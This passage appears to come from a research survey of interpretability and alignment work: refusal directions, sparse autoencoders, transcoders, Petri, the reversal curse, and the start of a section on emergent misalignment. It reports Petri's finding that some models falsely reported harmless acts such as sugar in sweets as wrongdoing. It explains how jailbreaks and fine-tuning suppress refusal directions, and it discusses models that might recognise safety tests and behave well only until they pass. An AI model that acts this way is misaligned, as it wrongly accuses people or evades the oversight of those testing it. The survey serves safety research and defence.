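The model's mistakes, when it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one, helped separate harmfulness from refusal. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the full prompt resembled those for requests it accepts. The first position therefore seems to reflect harmfulness, and the second mainly the decision to refuse.

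This pattern alone could not settle the matter, because the model might have misjudged those requests by the time it reached the second position. So Zhao and colleagues took a direction from each position and added it to harmless requests. Either direction could make the model refuse. They then attached a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", so this direction could produce refusals without changing the model's assessment of the request.

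The same distinction helps explain jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. *HARC* (2026) reports that different kinds of attack suppress one direction or the other.

### Refusals for other reasons

Chat models also refuse requests that are harmless but incomplete, impossible to answer or beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. A score of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the directions are clearly different but related.

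Adding them nevertheless had much the same effect. Whichever direction the researchers used, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused nearly everything. The refusals differed mainly in wording. A direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it is not human, and one from incomplete requests led it to briefly express confusion.

The claim that all 11 directions act as one control is a little too strong, because there was at least one exception. The researchers built their test set so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of it. Adding the direction for incomplete requests to Qwen 7B left its refusal rates close to that level, at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for harmless ones.

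When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusal much more broadly. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this may be because the different kinds share a core set of features and each adds some of its own.

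*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds differences between kinds of refusal. It compares requests that models refuse for lack of knowledge with requests they refuse as unsafe, using 213 matched sets of prompts. At every layer, the two kinds of refused request resembled each other less than the matched control prompts did.

Joad and colleagues studied three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones.

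### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, and refusal can depend on this text as well as on the refusal direction. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it always refused. Steering against the refusal direction reversed only a minority of the refusals when the original chain of thought was kept. Steering was as effective as in ordinary chat models only when the chain of thought changed too.

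A single direction can therefore still strongly influence refusal in this model, but partly through the reasoning that the model writes. Yang and colleagues tested only one small model and did not establish which parts of that reasoning sustain a refusal.

The refusal signal can also change as a model reasons. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracks it from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, the signal dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models, such as Phi and the thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop.

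### Defences built on the finding

If attacks work by suppressing one direction, developers can train a model to refuse without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, first checked whether attacks work this way. Successful jailbreaks from four quite different methods all shifted the model's activations away from refusal along roughly the same direction. When the researchers reset the direction to its normal value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks stopped working.

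They then fine-tuned three models to refuse harmful requests while the direction was suppressed. The models became harder to jailbreak and kept their general abilities. The method also took much less compute than the usual approach, which has to generate new attacks during training.

Coalson and Hong extended this idea to several directions. Their method finds a refusal direction, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the new direction the model now depends on, removes both, and trains again. Across six kinds of jailbreak, attacks on the resulting models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts.

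The wording of the training data may also matter. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and linked its fragile refusals to training examples that repeatedly opened the same way. More varied openings spread refusal over more dimensions and made it harder to remove. The evidence so far comes from this one small model, but if the result holds for larger ones, the single direction is partly a product of repetitive training data, which developers could easily change.

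Other defences use the separate signal for harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that classifies requests using the model's own activations. With Qwen2, it correctly identified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model. The harmfulness signal also persisted after fine-tuning taught a model to accept harmful requests. *HARC* instead fine-tunes the model to link its harmfulness and refusal directions. It reports a better balance of safety, ability and usability than six other defences.

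Most of these tests involve attackers who can only write prompts. Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it, and *Fool's Gold* (2026) notes that fine-tuning adapted to a defence has defeated this whole class of protections. One defence adds a decoy signal so that an attacker removes the wrong direction, but attackers who accounted for the decoy still succeeded 65% of the time. *Fool's Gold* assumes that an attacker will remove refusal, and tries to make the resulting harmful answers false.

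## How did fellows help make tools for looking inside models widely available?

MATS fellows helped develop sparse autoencoders and transcoders, two methods for splitting a model's activations and computations into readable parts. Anthropic's fellows later helped build free software for tracing a model's computations and testing its behaviour. Researchers have to choose a concept and write contrasting prompts for it before they can find a steering vector or the refusal direction. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions from ordinary text, and researchers work out afterwards what each one stands for.

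### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A *neuron* is one unit of a network, and its activation is a single number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a model by studying its neurons one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees this neuron become active cannot tell which of the four caused it.

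One likely explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in Korean. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap because there are more of them than dimensions. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few features are active at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

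A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to undo this overlap. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of numbers *c*, usually longer than *x* but with most entries at zero. Its decoder then uses *c* to rebuild the original vector. In the MATS paper, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

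*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

Each row of *M* is a direction of length one, and each number in *c* gives the amount of one direction. ReLU changes negative numbers to zero, and *b* lets the encoder ignore weak matches. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to make this loss as small as possible:

Loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α* Σᵢ |*c*ᵢ|

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The sum penalizes the amounts, which pushes the network to use few directions, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty.

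Suppose a model's activation for each token had two numbers, and the autoencoder had three directions: (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for legal language and (0.6, 0.8) for French contracts. It could rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly from 3 units of French and 4 of legal language, or from 5 units of French contracts. The amounts add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the single direction. With *b* = (−3, −4, 0), the encoder would output the second solution, (0, 0, 5).

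The example also shows a known flaw, which researchers call *absorption*. The text is in French, but the direction for French is at zero because a more specific direction is active in its place. A researcher who used the French direction to detect French would miss this text.

### What the MATS paper found

Lee Sharkey, the last author, had already tried sparse autoencoders with two other colleagues, and that work motivated the MATS paper. Hoagy Cunningham was the only MATS fellow on the paper, and Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs contributed as much as he did, so the paper is only partly a product of the fellowship. Ewart joined MATS the following winter. A typical training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

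The researchers mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open-weight models. To measure how interpretable a feature was, they had GPT-4 read passages that activated it and write a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on ten other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the description didn't help.

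The paper lists the scores for the first five features in one layer:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |

These scores average only about 0.3, so the features are "highly interpretable" only in comparison with the alternatives. In early layers, they scored far higher than single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, or directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

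The researchers also tested whether the features affect what the model does. They used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob and saved the feature values. Then they copied some of these values into a run on the original sentence and checked how closely the predictions matched those for the Vanessa version. They needed to copy fewer features than principal components, the directions found by one standard method, to get an equally close match.

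However, the features did not capture everything the model uses. When the researchers replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the rebuilt versions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, a large loss of accuracy.

### Anthropic's parallel work

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023, 19 days after the date MATS gives for the Cunningham paper. They mention that paper and describe the research behind it as independent of their own. Sparse autoencoders would therefore have reached the field that autumn even without MATS.

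Anthropic's study was more detailed but used a simpler model. The team trained its own one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, then split the neurons' activations into 4,096 features. It used 8 billion activation vectors, compared with 5 million to 50 million in the MATS paper. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with versions rebuilt from these features, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally gets from the neurons. An autoencoder with 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%. Cunningham and colleagues studied ordinary pretrained models with several layers, which are closer to the systems people use.

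Larger projects soon followed. Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied them to GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, so other researchers no longer had to train their own.

### How transcoders differ

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in a model, but not how the model computes one feature from another. Much of that computation happens in the *MLPs*, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. A typical feature involves so many MLP neurons that tracing its causes through them is rarely practical.

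Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski worked on this problem as MATS fellows with Neel Nanda. Others had suggested transcoders but had not explored them in detail. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP does, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input:

Loss = ‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + *λ* Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ|

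TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output, *z* lists the activations of its features, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Each feature reads along one direction and writes along another, so a short formula gives the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token:

contribution = *z* × (*d* · *e*)

Here *z* is the earlier feature's activation, *d* is the direction it writes and *e* is the direction the later feature reads. If *z* is 4 and the dot product of *d* and *e* is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 2 to the later one. Only *z* changes with the prompt, so the dot product describes a general connection inside the model.

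The researchers trace a whole computation by starting from one feature and finding the earlier features that contribute most to it. They repeat this for each of those features and discard the weaker links, which leaves a small graph of causes.

They tested the method by trying to work out what features in GPT-2 detect without reading the text that activated them. The graph for one feature led back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, so the researchers guessed that it detects semicolons in lists of academic citations. They confirmed this by reading the text. In a separate blind comparison, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder.

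The paper had 131 citations in May 2026, according to MATS, far fewer than the sparse autoencoder paper. However, *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) extends the method beyond language to models that biologists use to study individual cells.

### Attribution graphs and the open-source release

In March 2025 Anthropic published a more developed version of this approach, which it calls *attribution graphs*. Each graph maps the features that led a model to a particular output. Anthropic used *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features read from one layer and can write to all the layers after it. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas on the path from Dallas to Austin.

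Outsiders could not make attribution graphs for Claude because its weights are not public. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built an open-source library that makes them for open-weight models, and Anthropic released it in May 2025. The first models it supported included Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Users can change the value of a feature and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

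Interpretability researchers are the main users, but the release also made the method easier for newcomers to try. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, lets people create and share graphs in a browser without writing code or renting a graphics processor.

The graphs are incomplete. Transcoders only approximate the original MLPs, and both Dunefsky's method and Anthropic's take the model's attention patterns as given. A graph can therefore show that information moved from one word to another without explaining why the model attended to the first word.

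### Petri

Anthropic's fellows helped build Petri, a tool the company released in October 2025. Petri tests a model's behaviour without examining its activations, so it also works on closed models such as GPT and Claude.

A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an assistant that discovers fraud at the company where it works. An "auditor" model then plays the user, invents the tools and documents the situation needs, and holds a long conversation with the model under test. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, sycophancy and attempts to gain power, so researchers know which transcripts to read first.

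In Anthropic's first published test, Petri ran 111 scenarios on each of 14 models. Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. They may have been reacting more to the style of the story than to any harm, which a simple whistleblowing score would not have shown.

Anthropic has used Petri in its safety assessments of Claude. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used an early version when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. MATS fellows were also among the first users.

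### Negative results at Google DeepMind

Researchers studied sparse autoencoders extensively before anyone had shown that they were better than simpler methods at practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on one such task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

The simpler method was a *linear probe*, a classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples. The team trained it on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and tested it on new datasets, with jailbreaks it had not seen in training. It scored above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

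A classifier that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder did much worse and could not fit its training examples. Classifiers that used about 20 features could fit them but were still clearly worse than the probe on the new datasets. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

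They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations. On the new datasets, it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than a probe trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

Sparse autoencoders did help the team find a mistake in its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could achieve similar results on this kind of task too.

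The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of several disappointing results, including the poor steering scores in AxBench. The team said it still expected the method to have some uses.

### Random baselines and unstable features

Other critics questioned the scores that researchers use to judge sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models could not predict text, but in many settings their features scored about as well for interpretability as those of the trained models.

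The features in the random models were different in that they tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens and did not become more abstract in later layers. Bricken and colleagues had noticed a similar contrast in their one-layer model. The usual scores don't reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is easy to describe.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder close to its random starting point, and trained the rest as usual. The partly random autoencoders did nearly as well as the fully trained ones on every standard test:

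| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check what the autoencoders found. In the more realistic version of this experiment, three of the four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features, which is a problem for safety work if the dangerous features are rare.

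The partly random autoencoders still learned a lot from the data, because only one part was fixed. So the results in the table are stronger evidence against the tests than against sparse autoencoders.

Another problem is that the features depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. The two shared 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B and 42% on Pythia-160M. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret, so a single autoencoder probably misses meaningful ones. The older design, close to the one in the MATS paper, was more stable than TopK.

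### Replies and the position in 2026

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly address the problem of instability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that stable features account for most of an autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. In an artificial test, autoencoders with different starting values found the same small region of activation space but divided it differently. Groups of features may therefore be more reliable than single ones.

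Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the DeepMind test. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not beat a linear probe, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts need not work better on new data. He sees more promise in cases where researchers know that a model relies on something it should ignore, such as gender, but have no labelled data to isolate it. In his own test of this, people could remove the unwanted features by hand. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

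One DeepMind author replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoders had not found the right concept. This seems like a fair criticism of sparse autoencoders as a practical tool, though one classification task cannot show how useful they are for exploring an unfamiliar model.

The two sides still agreed on some points. Cunningham and colleagues had described an "ambitious dream" of listing all of a model's features and using the list to guarantee that the model would not, for example, deceive people. Smith and colleagues think current sparse autoencoders are far from this goal and doubt that a single true set of concepts exists. Marks agrees that the method is more like a clustering algorithm, which sorts data into useful groups, but thinks approximate descriptions can still be valuable.

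By October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) had reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They trace many of the conflicting results to differences in the tasks and in the methods used for comparison. For example, some favourable studies compared sparse autoencoders with classifiers that used only the last token's activations, and the autoencoders' advantage shrank against classifiers that combined information from every token.

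Simpler methods still outperform sparse autoencoders in some direct comparisons. In a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a difference in means taken from the residual stream scored 84.5, while one taken from sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that changing a feature can produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Researchers can therefore use a feature to control a model even when their explanation of the feature is wrong.

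## What did the reversal curse and out-of-context reasoning reveal about what models learn?

Language models can sometimes act on facts that appear only in their training data, but they often fail to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. Owain Evans and largely the same group of MATS fellows reported both results in September 2023. They changed the training data and observed how the models' answers changed, without looking inside the models.

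### Acting on a description

*Out-of-context reasoning* means using facts learned in training to answer a prompt that does not contain them. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues studied it in *Taken out of context* (2023) because it could undermine safety tests. Training data can include papers that describe such tests. A model that connected a prompt with those papers might recognise the test and behave well only until it had passed.

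The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots. One, Pangolin, answers in German, and another, Aardvark, responds to a country's name with that country's calling code. The training data contained no examples of these chatbots' answers. The researchers then asked the model how Pangolin would answer a question such as "What's the weather like today?" The prompt did not mention German, but the model had to reply in German to pass.

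After training on 300 copies of the same description, accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they trained on 300 ChatGPT paraphrases of each description instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. They did not know why paraphrases helped so much.

Larger models did better. When the training data also included sample answers from three other chatbots, the largest GPT-3 model averaged 37% on one version of the prompt and the smallest averaged 10%. Part of this gap reflects general ability, since small models were also worse at the tasks when the prompt contained the instructions. Results also varied widely between tasks. On that version of the prompt, the largest model always succeeded as the chatbot that repeats a fixed sentence but never answered in German.

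In a harder test, the model had to combine a document linking Pangolin to a fictional company called Latent with another describing what Pangolin does. The prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best average score was 9%, although with one prompt format GPT-3 models answered most of the German questions correctly.

The last experiment showed how such knowledge could affect later training. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train LLaMA-7B to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward for a review *y* was

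*R*(*y*) = *s*(*y*) + 10 × *g*(*y*)

Here *s* is between 0 and 1 and measures how positive the review is, and *g* is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. Models that had earlier been trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon wrote 88% of their reviews in German and earned an average reward of 9.16. Models without that training never found the bonus, and their average reward levelled off at 0.94.

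These tasks are artificial, and the researchers note that even a perfect score would not show that a model is dangerously aware of its situation. The reward experiment is still good evidence that a description in the training data can change which strategy a model later finds.

### Learning a fact in only one direction

While working on these experiments, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland noticed that models did not learn facts in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this by training models on facts about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In one set of 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and in another set of 30, the description always came first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases.

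The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model gave exactly the right answer to new questions.

| Order in the training data | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% figure is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A model might have learned the reverse fact too weakly to state it, so the researchers also checked the probabilities it assigned to names. Given a description, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random name from the training data. None of 12 statistical tests, on four sizes of GPT-3, showed a difference.

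The models still failed to reverse facts when the researchers added other facts that appeared in both orders, enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents for the smallest GPT-3 model, or repeated the test on Llama. But when the prompt contained a fact, nearly all the GPT-3 models reversed it perfectly. The models could therefore make the inference, but training on the fact had not led them to make it.

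### The celebrity test

In the best-known test of the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. This produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent, it named the celebrity in only 33% of cases. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

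The two percentages are not directly comparable. The second round used only pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the first direction, so it scored 100% on them in that direction by construction. The gap is therefore larger than the percentages suggest. The 33% is also generous, because the researchers gave GPT-4 ten attempts at each question, to allow for parents with several children, and required only one correct answer.

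This test is weaker evidence about the cause than the one with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in GPT-4's training data, or in which order. GPT-4 might also have withheld some answers because it was trained to protect privacy, so the researchers tested Llama models that had no such training. These were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

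### Why next-token training can cause this

GPT-3 learns by predicting the next token, so for a text with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, training reduces

Loss = −Σₜ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

If the name comes first in the text, training rewards the model for predicting the description from the name, but not the name from the description.

In principle, the probability of a description given a name contains information about the probability of the name given the description. Suppose there are 30 equally likely names, and a model gives a description a probability of 0.5 after the right name and 0.001 after each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the right name given the description should be 0.5 / (0.5 + 29 × 0.001), or about 0.95. But a language model does not apply Bayes' rule to its own predictions. It needs weights that produce the name when the description comes first,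 and training on a sentence with the name first does little to create them.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adds information about B to the model's representation of A, but doesn't add information about A to its representation of B. In the online discussion of the paper, Neel Nanda similarly compared the stored fact to an entry in a one-way look-up table. In his account of how a model recalls the name of Tom Cruise's mother, early attention heads combine "Tom" and "Cruise" at one token, and an MLP neuron then responds to the full name and promotes "Mary", "Lee" and "Pfeiffer". The model would need a separate entry to get from the mother to the son.

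Other groups found the same asymmetry at about the same time. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how much individual training examples influenced models of up to 52 billion parameters, and found that examples in the same order as the prompt had far more influence than reversed ones. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch and published a similar result a few days after the MATS paper. The discovery would therefore have come out in 2023 without the fellowship, though perhaps with a less memorable name and example.

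### Early objections and the authors' replies

The first version of the abstract called the result "a basic failure of logical deduction". When Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted it on a forum, critics pointed out that "A is B" often does not imply "B is A". For example, a white horse is a horse, but a horse need not be white. Some readers of Language Log's *The Reversal Curse* (2023) raised the same objection, though others replied that "the composer of Abyssal Melodies" can refer to only one person.

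*The Reversal Curse* gives a stronger reply, which holds even if a relation cannot be logically reversed. A text that links A and B should still make A somewhat more likely when B comes up, but in the paper's experiments it did not. The later abstract, which also appears in the conference version, drops the phrase about logical deduction and adds that models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt.

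Some critics questioned the tests. The authors conceded that Tom Cruise was a poor example, because his mother goes by more than one name. One critic reported teaching a model a reversed fact by training it on whole sentences instead of splitting them into a prompt and a completion. The authors replied that they had already trained on both parts, and that the critic had used only Tom Cruise, so the model might just have become more likely to say his name.

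A third objection was that the problem hardly matters, because facts people care about appear in both orders. The researchers agreed that it was probably "not a big deal in practice" for many facts. However, a recent or neglected scientific finding may appear in only one order, and a model doing research might need it in the other. This is a reasonable defence, but neither side had measured how often such cases arise.

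People also find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards, so the comparison with human learning is not simple. The authors accepted this but knew of no human effect as extreme as a complete failure to reverse a fact.

### Reversed text and other remedies

Several commenters suggested training models on reversed text. The researchers expected this to work but thought it avoided their question, which was whether a model could infer the reverse fact without seeing it in that order.

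*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. For example, "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time" would become "A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington". The reversed sentence is wrong as English, but it trains the model to predict the director from the film. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained only on forward text with the same amount of compute.

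Changing the training objective can also reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in gaps in text. GLM scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method, BICO, raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

Diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens in a flexible order instead of writing from left to right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains why the reversal curse affects them less, but it still occurs. *DiffER* (2026) describes a diffusion model that had almost perfect recall for questions like "Who is A's parent?" but did much worse on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer. The model also split names such as "Harry Potter" into unrelated parts.

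Ordinary next-token models can improve too. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversal tasks from almost zero to 50% by changing the fine-tuning data. The curse is therefore not a fixed limit of these models. This weakens the case made in Language Log's post, which called the original reversal curse paper one of the clearest recent arguments for combining neural networks with symbolic rules.

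A model that passes a reversal test may still store the two directions separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained to fill in hidden words. They answered reversed questions correctly only when training had explicitly made them predict the entity being asked for. The paper found little sign of a single representation for both directions, which fits Nanda's picture of separate entries.

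*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled experiments to separate the effect of word order from models' grasp of inverse relations, and traced the failures mainly to word order. When the training data contained both orders, models were almost equally accurate in both directions, so their grasp of inverse relations does not seem to be at fault.

### How much of the effect remains in recent models

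The gap is now much smaller in everyday factual questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving the model the passage that leads up to that fact, then asked about the fact in Wikipedia's order and in reverse.

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reverse questions. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

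In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. Another possible explanation is that when the options include the right name, a model can start from that name and check whether it leads to the description, which requires only the original direction. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model propose names and check them.

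The Wikipedia test does not show that newer models have learned to reverse facts by themselves, because many of these facts probably appear in the training data in both orders. Testing the original claim requires controlling the training data. Ma and colleagues did this and still found almost no success at reversal after training in one direction only. Their experiment used a small model, so it is weaker evidence about the largest ones.

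### Which fellows did the work

MATS also credits the four fellows on the reversal curse paper (Berglund, Tong, Kaufmann and Cooper Stickland) with *Taken out of context*. Tong designed the chatbot tests, and Berglund designed and ran the main reversal experiments. Balesni, who shares credit for discovering the reversal curse, is not on MATS's list. *Taken out of context* introduced the wider research question but had 123 citations by August 2026, about a quarter as many as *The Reversal Curse*.

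Alexander Meinke, another MATS fellow, continued this work with Evans in *Tell, Don't Show*. They fine-tuned models on general statements together with examples that sometimes contradicted them. The statements still affected the models' predictions when the two conflicted, but the effect was small and grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters. This qualifies the earlier finding that out-of-context reasoning improves with size.

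Meinke and Rudolf Laine were also the only two fellows among the nine people who created the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions testing what models know about themselves. Some ask a model to predict its own behaviour or tell whether a prompt comes from a test or real use. All 16 models in the study beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks.

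### Hidden facts and learned behaviour

In the forum discussion of the reversal curse, a co-author raised a harder kind of inference: whether a model could work out that a coin was biased if the results of many flips were scattered across different documents. Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They also fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris, although no training document said so. Such inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

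Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues tested in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) whether models could also describe behaviour they had learned from examples. They fine-tuned models to make risky economic choices or to write insecure code, using data that never described the behaviour. The models could often describe it anyway. For example, a model trained to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure.

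Both papers count as work by MATS alumni. MATS lists Treutlein as a fellow in winter 2022–23, working on a different project, and James Chua, a co-author of the second paper, was a fellow the following summer. Evans and Betley also used models trained on insecure code in their work on emergent misalignment.

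## Why can training on a narrow task make a model broadly misaligned?

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want, for example by giving malicious advice. Many researchers think the training strengthens a villainous character that the model already learned from ordinary text. Others have found that the effect depends heavily on the format of the training data and the test questions. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

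### An accidental discovery

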